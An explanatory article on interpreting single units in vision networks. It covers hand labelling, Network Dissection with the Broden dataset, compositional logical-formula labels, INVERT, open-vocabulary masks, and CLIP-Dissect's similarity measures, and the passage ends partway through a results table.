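# Interpreting individual units in vision networks: dissection, automatic labelling and training with competition

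## What a unit is and what it means to label one

Unit labelling, also called neuron explanation or neuron description, means assigning a word or short phrase to a single component of a trained neural network. In an image model, this component is usually a unit, or neuron, which is one of a layer's outputs and gives a number, its activation, for every image. Engineers choose how many units each layer has, but not what each unit responds to. Training determines that by adjusting millions of weights until the network's answers improve. It does not produce a description of each unit in words, so researchers try to supply one afterwards by labelling.

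### Units in a convolutional network

A photograph enters a network as a grid of pixels, with three numbers at each position for red, green and blue. In a convolutional network, each unit of a layer has a filter, a small block of weights that slides over the grid. At every position, the network multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them, sums the products and applies a simple non-linear function. The resulting grid of activations is the unit's activation map. The maps of all the units in a layer, stacked like the photograph's three colour grids, form the input to the next layer. Engineers call each map a channel, and each channel counts as one unit however many positions it has. Researchers who need a single number per image usually take the mean or maximum of the map.

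Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied a version of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. Its first layer has 96 units with maps of 55 by 55 positions, and its fifth has 256 units with maps of 13 by 13. Each position in a map depends on a part of the photograph called its receptive field, which is larger in later layers. The convolutional layers are followed by two layers of 4,096 units each. These units have no map, only one number per image. The final layer has a score for every class.

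In most convolutional networks the non-linear function is ReLU, max(*x*, 0), which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. Vision transformers use GELU, which *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defines as *x*Φ(*x*), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below *x*. The "unit" in both names means the function, not a unit of a layer. GELU is close to *x* for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones, but it dips below zero for smaller negative inputs, so that an input of −1 gives about −0.16. A ReLU unit can therefore be off in the strict sense, with an activation of exactly zero, while for GELU the researcher has to choose a cutoff for what counts as off.

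### Units in a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, an architecture from machine translation, to images with as few changes as possible. The model cuts an image into square patches, for example of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 196 patches for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. It turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in the size called ViT-Base), and adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. It also places one extra vector, the class token, in front of the patch vectors. The class token starts out the same for every image.

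ViT-Base has twelve layers, each with an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. In the attention block, every position gathers information from all the others, which is how the class token gets information about the picture. The MLP block works on each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies GELU to each of them, and compresses the result back to 768. Each block adds its output to its input. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the class token's vector.

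The 3,072 numbers in the middle of an MLP block are its hidden units. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of the same kind of work on text models, define a transformer's neurons in this way too. Hidden unit *j* computes

*a*ⱼ = GELU(**w**ⱼ · **x** + *b*ⱼ),

where **x** is the normalised vector at one position and **w**ⱼ and *b*ⱼ are weights from training. The model applies the same weights at every position, so for a 224-pixel image one unit has 197 activations, 196 at the patches and one at the class token. Laid out in their original places, the patch activations form a grid much like the activation map of a convolutional unit. The activation at the class token is a single number for the whole image.

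### ImageNet, Places365 and CLIP

Studies of units often use two collections of photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the benchmark that most people mean by "ImageNet". A classifier must name the object in each photograph from a list of 1,000 categories, only one of which is correct. The usual score in the annual contest was top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the correct category was not among the system's five guesses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error as 28.2% in 2010 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest.

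Images in Places365 are labelled by scene instead of by object. The dataset, described in *Places* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2016), covers 365 kinds of place, such as bedroom or ski resort, and its standard version has about 1.8 million training images. "Elevator" is an object in ImageNet, whereas in Places it may be the elevator's door, its interior or the lobby in front of it. A scene classifier gets no labels for the objects in a room, so it is useful for finding units that have learned to detect objects without being trained to.

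CLIP learns from captions instead of a fixed list of categories. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. It consists of two encoders, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. The model compares the two by cosine similarity,

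cos(**u**, **v**) = **u** · **v** / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training proceeds in batches of *N* pairs. The objective raises the similarity of the *N* true pairs and lowers that of the *N*² − *N* false ones; more exactly, for every image the model must pick out its own text from the batch, and for every text its own image. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each true pair competed with a great many false ones.

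After training, CLIP can classify photographs into categories it wasn't trained on. It encodes the name of each category and picks the name whose vector is most similar to the image's. On ImageNet, this matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on. CLIP is useful for labelling units because it can score how well any word fits any image without a human annotator. Its image encoder is also a vision network, either convolutional or a transformer, whose own units can be labelled.

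### What a label claims

To label a unit "dog" is to claim that images containing dogs raise its activation. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, describe such a label as an approximation in words of the function that maps an input to the unit's activation.

For example, in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on Places365. None of the 365 categories is "airplane", although images in several, such as "hangar" and "runway", often contain airplanes. Unit 150 of the last convolutional layer nevertheless activated strongly on airplanes. The researchers then tested the unit on ImageNet, whose photographs the network had never trained on, by classifying an image as an airplane whenever the highest value in the unit's activation map exceeded a fixed threshold.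 This separated ImageNet's two airplane categories from the others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing, so "airplane" is a good but approximate label for the unit.

A label describes what excites a unit, but it doesn't show whether the unit affects the network's answer. In the last layer of a vision transformer, for example, a hidden unit's activation at a patch cannot change the classification, because the classifier uses only the class token and no later attention block can carry information to it from the patches. A researcher could label such a unit accurately and still learn nothing about the decision.

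Finding out what a unit does requires intervening on it. Bau and colleagues set units of the scene network to zero and measured how well the network could still tell ski resorts from other places. The four units whose removal reduced accuracy most had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and removing all four cut accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. The labels matched the units' effects, but only removing the units showed this. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites an earlier finding that removing units selective for one class did no more harm to overall accuracy than removing other units. The two findings are compatible, since a unit can be important for one class out of hundreds and barely affect average accuracy.

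A label, as commonly used, does not imply that the unit responds only to the labelled concept. Suppose a unit activates equally strongly for cat faces and the fronts of cars. The label "cat face" is true of it but omits the cars. A unit like this, which responds to more than one concept, is polysemantic, while a unit that responds to only one is monosemantic. Feldhus and Kopf regard polysemanticity as a basic obstacle to explaining networks neuron by neuron, and attribute it to models storing more concepts than they have neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues apply a stricter standard to labels, under which a good label should also make clear which inputs leave the unit inactive. "Cat face" fails this standard because it wrongly suggests that the unit is inactive for the fronts of cars.

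### Labelling by hand

The obvious way to label a unit is to look at the images that activate it most. Zhou and colleagues did this systematically in 2014 with two networks of the same AlexNet design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on an earlier version of Places, which had 2.4 million photographs from 205 scene categories.

"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" first located the part of an image responsible for a unit's high activation. The method was to cover a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, record how much the activation changed, and repeat this at about 5,000 positions per image. In the last pooled convolutional layer of the scene network, the responsible regions averaged 72 pixels a side, much smaller than the 195 pixels a side that the design allows a unit to draw on.

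Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then saw the 60 images that most activated a unit, each reduced to the relevant region. They described the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and sorted the theme into one of six groups, from simple colours and lines up to whole scenes. Zhou and colleagues mixed in three decoys with strongly negative scores, which workers had to reject before they could submit the task. The researchers defined a label's precision as the share of images that fitted the theme, and analysed only units above 75%. About 60% of the units in each layer passed. For the rest, workers found no theme that consistently fitted the top images.

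Units in early layers mostly responded to colours and simple patterns, and units in later layers to objects and scenes. The scene network had more object units than the ImageNet network, although its training data had no object labels. In its last pooled layer of 256 units, 15 responded to buildings and 6 to lamps, each to a different kind of lamp. Another 115 did not detect objects. The number of units for an object correlated moderately (0.54) with how common the object was in a separate set of annotated scenes, and strongly (0.84) with how often it was the most informative object for telling scenes apart. This suggests the network had learned to detect the objects that help distinguish scenes, but a correlation across object types does not show that the network uses any particular unit.

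The method uses only a unit's 60 top images, so it reveals nothing about the weaker activations that make up most of the unit's output. It is also slow. ViT-Base has 36,864 hidden units in its MLP blocks, and labelling each one once from 60 images would take 2.2 million human judgements. Later methods replaced the workers. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used images that people had annotated in advance, and subsequent methods used models such as CLIP.

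### Why people want labels, and the order of work

Oikarinen and colleagues concede that the usual reason for labelling units, to understand a model and so make it safer and more reliable, is vague and hard to measure. But labels have more concrete uses. If a network recognises ski resorts largely through a snow unit, one might suspect a bias against ski resorts photographed in summer and test for it. Labels can also help explain errors. Bau and colleagues analysed adversarial attacks, small changes to an image that make a classifier fail, as attacks on the units most important for a class. They also edited images by switching units on or off. In a network that generates images of churches, switching off 20 tree units removed more than half of the tree pixels, and switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings but not to the sky.

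Because each of these uses needs more than a plausible word, a researcher first labels the units, then checks the labels on images that weren't used to choose them. The researcher then tests each unit's effect, usually by ablation, which means setting the unit to zero or another fixed value and measuring the change in the output. For some units, no label will fit, or several will only partly fit. It may then help to reconsider what counts as a unit. Oikarinen and colleagues allow any single number that the network computes from its input, so a direction (a weighted combination of units) can replace a channel. If the labels are still poor, the remaining option is to retrain the network so that its units are easier to label, for instance by making them compete to be active.

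## Matching units to concepts labelled pixel by pixel

Network dissection labels a unit by comparing its activation maps with photographs in which people have outlined objects, parts and other concepts. If a unit is active mostly where annotators marked lamps, its label is "lamp". Researchers can reuse these annotations for any number of units and networks. Bau and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 for convolutional networks. Most later methods of this kind replace one of its basic steps and keep the rest.

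### The Broden dataset

The probe dataset is called Broden, for "broadly and densely labelled". Bau and colleagues assembled it from five existing collections: ADE (scenes, with their objects and parts), Pascal-Context (objects), Pascal-Part (parts of objects), OpenSurfaces (materials) and the Describable Textures Dataset. It has 1,197 concepts in six categories.

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept |
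|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The categories add up to 1,376, perhaps because some words belong to more than one of them.

In Broden, scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, while most other labels apply to individual pixels. An algorithm gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. The researchers merged synonyms, ignored positional distinctions such as "left" and "top", and dropped any label with fewer than ten images. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel that Pascal-Part marks as the left front leg of a cat is labelled "cat" and "leg" in Broden, and also "black" if the cat is black.

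### From activation map to label

To label unit *k*, the researcher runs the network on every image **x** in Broden and records the unit's activation map, *A*ₖ(**x**). The network needs no further training. From all positions in all these maps, the researcher computes the threshold *T*ₖ that the unit exceeds 0.5% of the time:

P(*a*ₖ > *T*ₖ) = 0.005.

Each unit has its own threshold, so a unit with generally large activations has no advantage over one with small activations.

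An activation map is much coarser than the photograph, so the next step enlarges it to the resolution of the annotations by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of the nearest values. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold form the unit's binary mask, *M*ₖ(**x**). If *L*c(**x**) is the set of pixels that carry concept *c*, the score is the intersection over union of the two sets across the dataset:

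IoU(*k*, *c*) = Σ |*M*ₖ(**x**) ∩ *L*c(**x**)| / Σ |*M*ₖ(**x**) ∪ *L*c(**x**)|.

The numerator counts the pixels in both sets, and the denominator counts the pixels in at least one. The sums leave out images that have no label from the same category as *c*. For example, a photograph from the texture collection has no object labels, so the lack of a "dog" label doesn't mean that the photograph has no dog in it.

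The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label if that IoU is above 0.04. Bau and colleagues call a labelled unit a detector for its concept. To compare layers, they count unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts among a layer's labels, so ten units labelled "lamp" add only one to the count.

### What the two cut-offs let through

The choice of 0.5% limits the scores a unit can reach, because the IoU cannot exceed the smaller area divided by the larger. If a unit's mask covers 0.5% of all pixels and a concept covers 2%, the IoU is at most 0.5/2 = 0.25, even when the mask lies wholly inside the concept. A concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels or less than 0.02% therefore cannot pass 0.04. These limits are approximate, because the threshold comes from the whole dataset while the IoU sums run over a subset of images, on which the unit may be active more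 or less often.

The 0.04 cut-off, however, is lenient. For the concept that covers 2% of pixels, a unit passes if about 19% of its mask falls on the concept. The cut-off is about ten times the IoU expected of a randomly placed mask (about 0.004), but it still allows four fifths of the unit's mask to lie elsewhere. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) reports that in the last layer of ResNet-18, a small residual network, on average only 14% of a unit's top activations fell within the concept that Network Dissection had chosen for it.

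In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) varied the share of activations in the mask from 0.25% to 4%. With a smaller share, they missed some objects. With a larger one, more units received labels for colours, textures and large regions, as expected from the limits on area. Two units labelled "painting" and "horse" at 0.5% matched "brown" best when the mask was larger. Both units respond to brown things in general, and only their highest activations are specific to paintings or horses. Changing the 0.04 cut-off altered the number of detectors but left the ranking of the networks stable, so the cut-off matters less when comparing networks.

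### How people rated the labels

Bau and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge the labels dissection gave to units in an AlexNet trained on the 205-category version of Places. Workers in the 2014 study of this network had already described its units by hand. The researchers kept the units whose descriptions other workers accepted, and called these interpretable. Raters then saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of those regions. The phrase came from either a person or dissection, and raters did not know which.

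| Layer | Interpretable units | Human labels judged descriptive | Dissection labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result at conv1 to the vocabulary, because Broden's few colours and textures suit only a minority of the units there. The breakdown by Zhou and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. At conv5, raters accepted 86% of dissection's labels for scene units and 75% for object units, but only 39% for texture units. They accepted 96% of the human labels for those texture units. Dissection labelled one conv4 unit "crosswalk", while people had described it as "horizontal lines".

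The percentages cover only units that people could describe, so 71% is not the share of all conv5 units with a good label. The test also covers only each unit's top images, as labelling by hand does.

### What researchers found when they compared networks

Dissection uses the same images and concepts for every network, so its results can be compared across networks. Bau and colleagues concentrated on the last convolutional layer, which has the most labels for objects and parts.

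ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet (which Zhou and colleagues added later), VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Deeper networks tended to have more, but wide layers also raise the count, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. AlexNet has 256 units in its last convolutional layer, compared with 2,048 in a large ResNet. VGG had the most unique detectors relative to its number of units.

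Networks trained on Places had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, which agrees with the hand labels from 2014. Broden may account for part of the difference, because many of its object labels come from ADE, a collection of scenes.

The training task also affected which concepts the units detected. Self-supervised networks learn from images without human labels by solving an artificial task, such as restoring the colours of a grey photograph or reassembling a picture from shuffled pieces. AlexNets trained this way had many texture detectors but few object detectors. The one that learned to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its inputs had no colour. However, object detectors can arise without category labels. Zhou and colleagues found many in a ResNet-18 that they had trained from scratch to write captions.

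Bau and colleagues also retrained the same AlexNet under different conditions, with accuracies between 49.2% and 50.5%. Three runs from different random starting weights gave similar numbers of detectors. Without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, the network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalization, which rescales each layer's activations during training, considerably reduced the number of detectors, although accuracy rose slightly. The researchers suspect that rescaling makes it easier for a network to spread concepts over mixtures of units. In another experiment, they randomly rotated a layer, which replaces every unit with such a mixture. The rotation removed 80% of the unique detectors without losing any information. Batch normalization alone cannot determine the number of detectors, since ResNet and DenseNet also use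 it and had the most.

To test the effect of width, the researchers removed AlexNet's two layers of 4,096 units and widened the last convolutional layer from 256 units to 768. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point, and the number of unique detectors rose markedly. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, did not add significantly more detectors. The gain may not be due to width alone, because the researchers removed the two layers at the same time.

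Labels also change during training. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, and some units detected roads before they detected cars or airplanes. When Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued its training on Places365, 139 of the 256 units kept their label. Most of the other 117 switched to a concept that looked similar in shape, texture or colour. One unit changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls.

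Finally, Bau and colleagues asked whether networks with more object detectors are also more useful for other tasks. They trained a linear classifier on each network's last convolutional layer to recognise human actions in the action40 benchmark. Networks with more unique object detectors tended to score higher. But the supervised and self-supervised networks formed two separate clusters, so the difference in training may explain much of this correlation. A ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet scored highest, although it had fewer object detectors than one trained on Places365.

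### Formulas instead of single concepts

Network Dissection gives each unit a single concept, even if the unit responds to several concepts or to something Broden doesn't label. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extends the labels to logical formulas with AND, OR and NOT. The mask for "water OR river" contains every pixel with either label, and adding "AND NOT blue" removes the blue ones. Each formula is still scored by the IoU between its mask and the unit's mask.

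With about 1,200 concepts, three ways of joining them and at most three concepts per formula, there are some 15 billion possible formulas, far too many to try them all. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search. They scored each concept on its own and kept the ten best. They then extended each of these with every other concept, kept the ten best results, and repeated this step until the formulas reached a maximum length.

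For the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. With the single label "bullring", one unit had an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula raised this to 0.17 and included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, so the unit responds to sports grounds more generally. Part of the average increase is automatic, because a search that allows long formulas can still choose short ones. For this reason, La Rosa and colleagues warn against judging formulas by IoU alone.

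Mu and Andreas also inspected the formulas of 128 units by hand. They judged 40 units (31%) to be polysemantic and found a coherent meaning for the other 88. For 50 of these, the formula combined related concepts, such as different kinds of tower. For another 28, the concepts were unrelated but the images had something in common. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a unit that detects vertical rails, a concept that Broden doesn't have. The remaining ten units detected a narrower version of a Broden concept, such as water that isn't blue. A long formula can partly make up for a concept missing from Broden, but a person has to look at the images to name that concept.

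The formulas also helped to predict errors. The unit for non-blue water contributed strongly to the class "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas coloured the water in a photograph blue, several networks changed their prediction from "swimming hole" to "grotto". They chose such examples by hand, and some failed on networks other than the one they had labelled.

Beam search can miss the best formula because it discards combinations that start badly. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025, revised May 2026) introduces a search that is guaranteed to find it. For each partial formula, the search computes an upper and a lower limit on the IoU that adding more concepts could achieve. If the upper limit is below the best lower limit found so far, it drops that formula and every formula that would be built from it. On Broden, with up to three concepts,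 beam search returned a suboptimal formula for 9% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. The differences in score were small. Among the affected ResNet-18 units, the average IoU was 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the optimal formulas.

Two formulas with the same IoU can suggest different things about a unit. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so nothing supports this reading. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but applies the exception only to flowers, which do occur in dining rooms.

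Guaranteeing an optimal result takes about 96 minutes per unit on Broden, compared with two minutes for a beam search that uses the same estimates to skip weak candidates. Processing a layer of 512 units one after another would take about 34 days instead of 18 hours. On a dataset of street scenes with 25 concepts that never overlap, the optimal search took less than a tenth of a second per unit.

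### Activations below the top 0.5%

A formula found in this way describes only a unit's highest activations, so La Rosa and colleagues extended the method to the rest. They used *k*-means, an algorithm that groups similar values, to divide each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges. For each range, they made a mask of the pixels whose activations lie within it and searched for a formula of up to three concepts. Five searches per unit would have been too slow with the original method, which took over an hour for one search. They estimated scores from the size and position of the concept masks, so they computed the exact IoU for about 130 formulas per unit instead of 40,000, and a search took less than two minutes.

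Average IoU was highest in the lowest activation range (0.27) and lowest in the highest range (0.09). The high figure is misleading, because formulas for the lowest range were mostly lists of common colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recurred across units. La Rosa and colleagues also found such formulas in every range of untrained networks, so the search evidently returns them by default when there is no pattern to find. Of 128 units sampled from the trained ResNet-18, 93% had a default formula in the lowest range and 37% in the second lowest. Default formulas were almost absent in the top three ranges. In a layer of DenseNet-161 without ReLU, where activations can be negative, they were most common in the middle range, around zero.

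Between the extremes, lower activations often corresponded to general concepts such as buildings or sky, and higher ones to specific objects within those surroundings. One unit responded to streets in every range, but in increasingly specific contexts. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues counted a unit as polysemantic if the formulas for its ranges were unrelated. About 85% of units met this criterion, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found to be polysemantic at the strongest activations. Both figures rest on subjective judgement, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many units with a clear label fit it only at their strongest activations.

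Dividing activations into ranges makes the 0.5% threshold unnecessary, but the formulas then depend on where the clustering algorithm sets the boundaries. La Rosa and colleagues chose five ranges because using more mostly produced repeated labels and lower scores.

### Labels for whole images

It takes much less work to list the objects in a photograph than to outline them. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) introduced INVERT, a method that needs only such lists. It reduces each activation map to its maximum, which leaves one activation *a*(**x**) per image, and scores a concept by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Apart from ties, this is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it:

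AUC = P(*a*(**x**⁺) > *a*(**x**⁻)),

where **x**⁺ has the concept and **x**⁻ does not. Suppose a unit's activations are 9, 7 and 4 on three images with dogs and 5 and 2 on two images without. The dog image has the higher activation in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC for "dog" is 0.83. An AUC of 1 would mean perfect separation, and 0.5 is what an unrelated concept would score. The calculation uses the order of all the activations, so there is no threshold to choose.

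INVERT can also combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and it tests whether an AUC is statistically significant. A setting controls how broad the labels are. For one ResNet-18 unit, raising it gave broader labels with a lower AUC.

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* compared INVERT with Network Dissection on output units, whose correct labels are known from training. INVERT was at least as accurate in every test, even on segmentation networks, where Network Dissection used pixel masks and INVERT used only image labels. However, output units are an easy case because each has a single intended meaning that is in the concept set. Image labels also don't show where a concept appears in an image. If most dogs in the probe dataset stand on grass, INVERT may be unable to tell a dog unit from a grass unit, whereas pixel masks would separate them.

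INVERT reduces the work of annotation but still needs a labelled dataset, which *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating unit labels, lists as a constraint. *CoSy* also notes that INVERT takes more computation than CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match units to words.

### Masks from a segmentation model

Another way to save labour is to keep the pixel masks but have a model produce them. Bau and colleagues did this in their 2020 study with a segmentation model, a network that assigns a concept to every pixel, so people need to annotate images only to train that model. This is especially convenient for image generators, which the team also dissected, because nobody has annotated the images a generator produces. But an ordinary segmentation model can label only the concepts in its training data, so the vocabulary stays fixed.

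Open-vocabulary segmentation models combine a segmentation network with an image-text model such as CLIP, and can label pixels using any list of words. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) used one such model, CAT-Seg, to produce the masks and searched for formulas of up to three concepts in five activation ranges. The user can supply several lists, for example one of bird species and one of bird parts. The model segments each image once per list, so a pixel can belong to both a species and a part.

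La Rosa and Gilpin first tested this on ADE20K, a version of the ADE collection with human masks, using a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. In the highest activation range, average IoU was 0.079 with CAT-Seg's masks, 0.070 with human masks and 0.065 with those of a closed-vocabulary segmentation model. Each figure measures overlap with a different set of masks, so CAT-Seg's small advantage shows only that its masks fit the units about as well as human ones, not that the labels are better.

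The choice of masks affects the labels. The formulas from human and model masks shared 86% of their concepts in the lowest range but only 56% in the highest. Some disagreements are harmless, such as "CD player" against "video player" for what is probably the same kind of object. Others come from errors by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. Sometimes neither source had the right concept, typically because the unit responded to a visual pattern that isn't in the list of concepts.

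Open vocabularies are most useful where no suitable annotations exist. La Rosa and Gilpin labelled the 2,048 units in the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained to classify bird species on the CUB dataset. To use human masks, they had to take ADE20K as the probe dataset, and the resulting labels included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328. The closed-vocabulary model could segment the bird photographs, but its labels were often no more specific than "bird" or "animal". CAT-Seg, with a list of concepts tailored to birds, gave labels for species and colours.

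One hundred people rated the formulas on a scale from 1 to 5. For the bird classifier, formulas made with CAT-Seg averaged 4.30 for relevance to the task, compared with 2.59 for those made with the closed-vocabulary model and 1.51 for those made with human masks from ADE20K. The closed-vocabulary model scored higher than CAT-Seg (3.83 against 3.32) on whether the concepts appeared in the highlighted regions. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute this to the label "bird", which a lay rater can hardly mark as wrong.

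With an open vocabulary, users can also correct the concept set after seeing the results. One unit of the scene network seemed to respond to shop windows, for which ADE20K has no label, and its formula listed brand names instead. When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the new formula included them and had a higher IoU. The user changes only the list of candidates, so a suggested concept that fits the unit less well than the existing ones does not enter the formula. Someone still has to notice that a concept is missing, and segmentation models remain weak on patterns. La Rosa and Gilpin tested their methods only on convolutional networks, and in their work on optimal formulas they leave transformers to future research.

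## Matching units to words with an image-text model

Open-vocabulary segmentation models still have to assign a concept to each pixel. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses no pixel masks. It uses CLIP to score how well each candidate word fits each whole image, then labels a unit with the word whose scores across the images best match the unit's activations. Because the method needs no annotated images or training, researchers can use it with any collection of photographs and any list of words.

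### The procedure

CLIP-Dissect starts from a table with a row for each probe image and a column for each concept. If **I** is CLIP's vector for image *x* and **T** its vector for concept *t*, the entry for the pair is

*S*(*x*, *t*) = **I** · **T**,

which equals the cosine similarity if both vectors have length 1. The table does not involve the network under study, so the researcher can compute it once and use it for every unit.

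Next, the researcher runs the network on the same images and averages each activation map, which gives each unit a list of activations, one per image. Each concept already has a column of CLIP scores for these images, and the unit's label is the concept whose column is most similar to its list. Suppose a unit's mean activations on photographs of a beagle, a poodle, a bus and a lamp are 8, 7, 0 and 1. CLIP's scores for "dog" should also be high for the first two photographs and low for the others, so "dog" fits the unit better than "vehicle".

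On a single graphics processor, CLIP-Dissect labelled every unit in five layers of ResNet-50 in 3 minutes and 50 seconds. Network Dissection took more than 4 hours, and the search for logical formulas took well over 14 hours.

### Four ways to measure the match

The simplest measure is the cosine similarity between the unit's list and the concept's column. It works badly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that barely activate the unit.

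Rank reorder compares the order of the images by unit activation with their order by CLIP score for a concept. It rearranges the unit's activations so that the highest goes to the image with the highest CLIP score, the second highest to the next image, and so on. The similarity is the negative distance between the rearranged list and the original, so it reaches its maximum of zero when the two orders are identical. Oikarinen and Weng applied rank reorder to the top 5% of images for each unit.

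WPMI (weighted pointwise mutual information) uses only *B*ₖ, the set of images that most activate unit *k*. Oikarinen and Weng used the top 28. WPMI first turns CLIP's scores for an image into probabilities across the concept set:

*p*(*t* | *x*) = exp(*a* *S*(*x*, *t*)) / Σᵤ exp(*a* *S*(*x*, *u*)),

where the sum runs over all concepts *u*, and a larger *a* shifts more of the probability to the best-fitting ones. The similarity is then

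WPMI(*t*, *k*) = Σ ln *p*(*t* | *x*) − λ ln *p*(*t*),

with the sum over the images in *B*ₖ. The first term is the log probability that the concept fits all of these images. The second corrects for concepts that would fit almost any set of images, and λ sets the strength of the correction. To estimate *p*(*t*), the method calculates how probable the concept is for the top images of each unit in the layer, and takes the average. A unit's label therefore depends slightly on the other units in its layer.

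### SoftWPMI

WPMI weights a unit's top 28 images equally and excludes the rest, although the right number may differ from unit to unit. SoftWPMI replaces the fixed set with a membership *m*ₖ(*x*), the probability that image *x* shows what the unit responds to. In the experiments, membership fell linearly from 0.998 for the image with the highest activation to 0.97 for the hundredth, and was zero for all others.

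In WPMI, each image in the set multiplies the concept's probability by *p*(*t* | *x*), and an image outside the set multiplies it by 1, which changes nothing. If the image belongs to the set with probability *m*ₖ(*x*), the expected factor is

*m*ₖ(*x*) *p*(*t* | *x*) + (1 − *m*ₖ(*x*)) = 1 + *m*ₖ(*x*)(*p*(*t* | *x*) − 1).

On the assumption that the memberships of different images are independent, the factors can be multiplied. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

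SoftWPMI(*t*, *k*) = Σ ln[1 + *m*ₖ(*x*)(*p*(*t* | *x*) − 1)] − λ ln *p*(*t*).

The correction works as before, except that *p*(*t*) is also computed from soft memberships. When every membership is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to WPMI.

Suppose only two images count, with memberships of 0.998 and 0.97, and CLIP gives the concept probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 for them, respectively. The two factors are 1 − 0.998 × 0.1 = 0.900 and 1 − 0.97 × 0.2 = 0.806, so the sum is ln(0.900) + ln(0.806), or about −0.32. With λ = 1, the value Oikarinen and Weng used, a concept that fits most units (*p*(*t*) = 0.7) would score 0.04, and one that fits few units (*p*(*t*) = 0.1) would score 1.98.

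Actual probabilities are usually far smaller than in this example because CLIP spreads them over thousands of concepts, so the memberships matter much more. If an image's probability for a concept rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the score increases by 0.36 when the image ranks first but by only 0.03 when it ranks hundredth. In WPMI, the increase would be 2.3 for any of the 28 images. SoftWPMI also limits the harm from a single mismatch. A probability close to zero for one top image can rule out a concept in WPMI, but it lowers the SoftWPMI score by at most 6.2.

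### Tests on units with known labels

Oikarinen and Weng compared the four measures by labelling the output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The correct label for an output unit is the name of its class, so the labels can be checked without human judgement. They used the 1,000 class names as the concept set and counted exact matches.

| Similarity function | CIFAR-100 images | Broden images | ImageNet validation images | ImageNet validation and Broden |
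|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 8.5% | 5.7% | 15.9% | 11.4% |
| Rank reorder | 36.3% | 57.5% | 89.8% | 89.9% |
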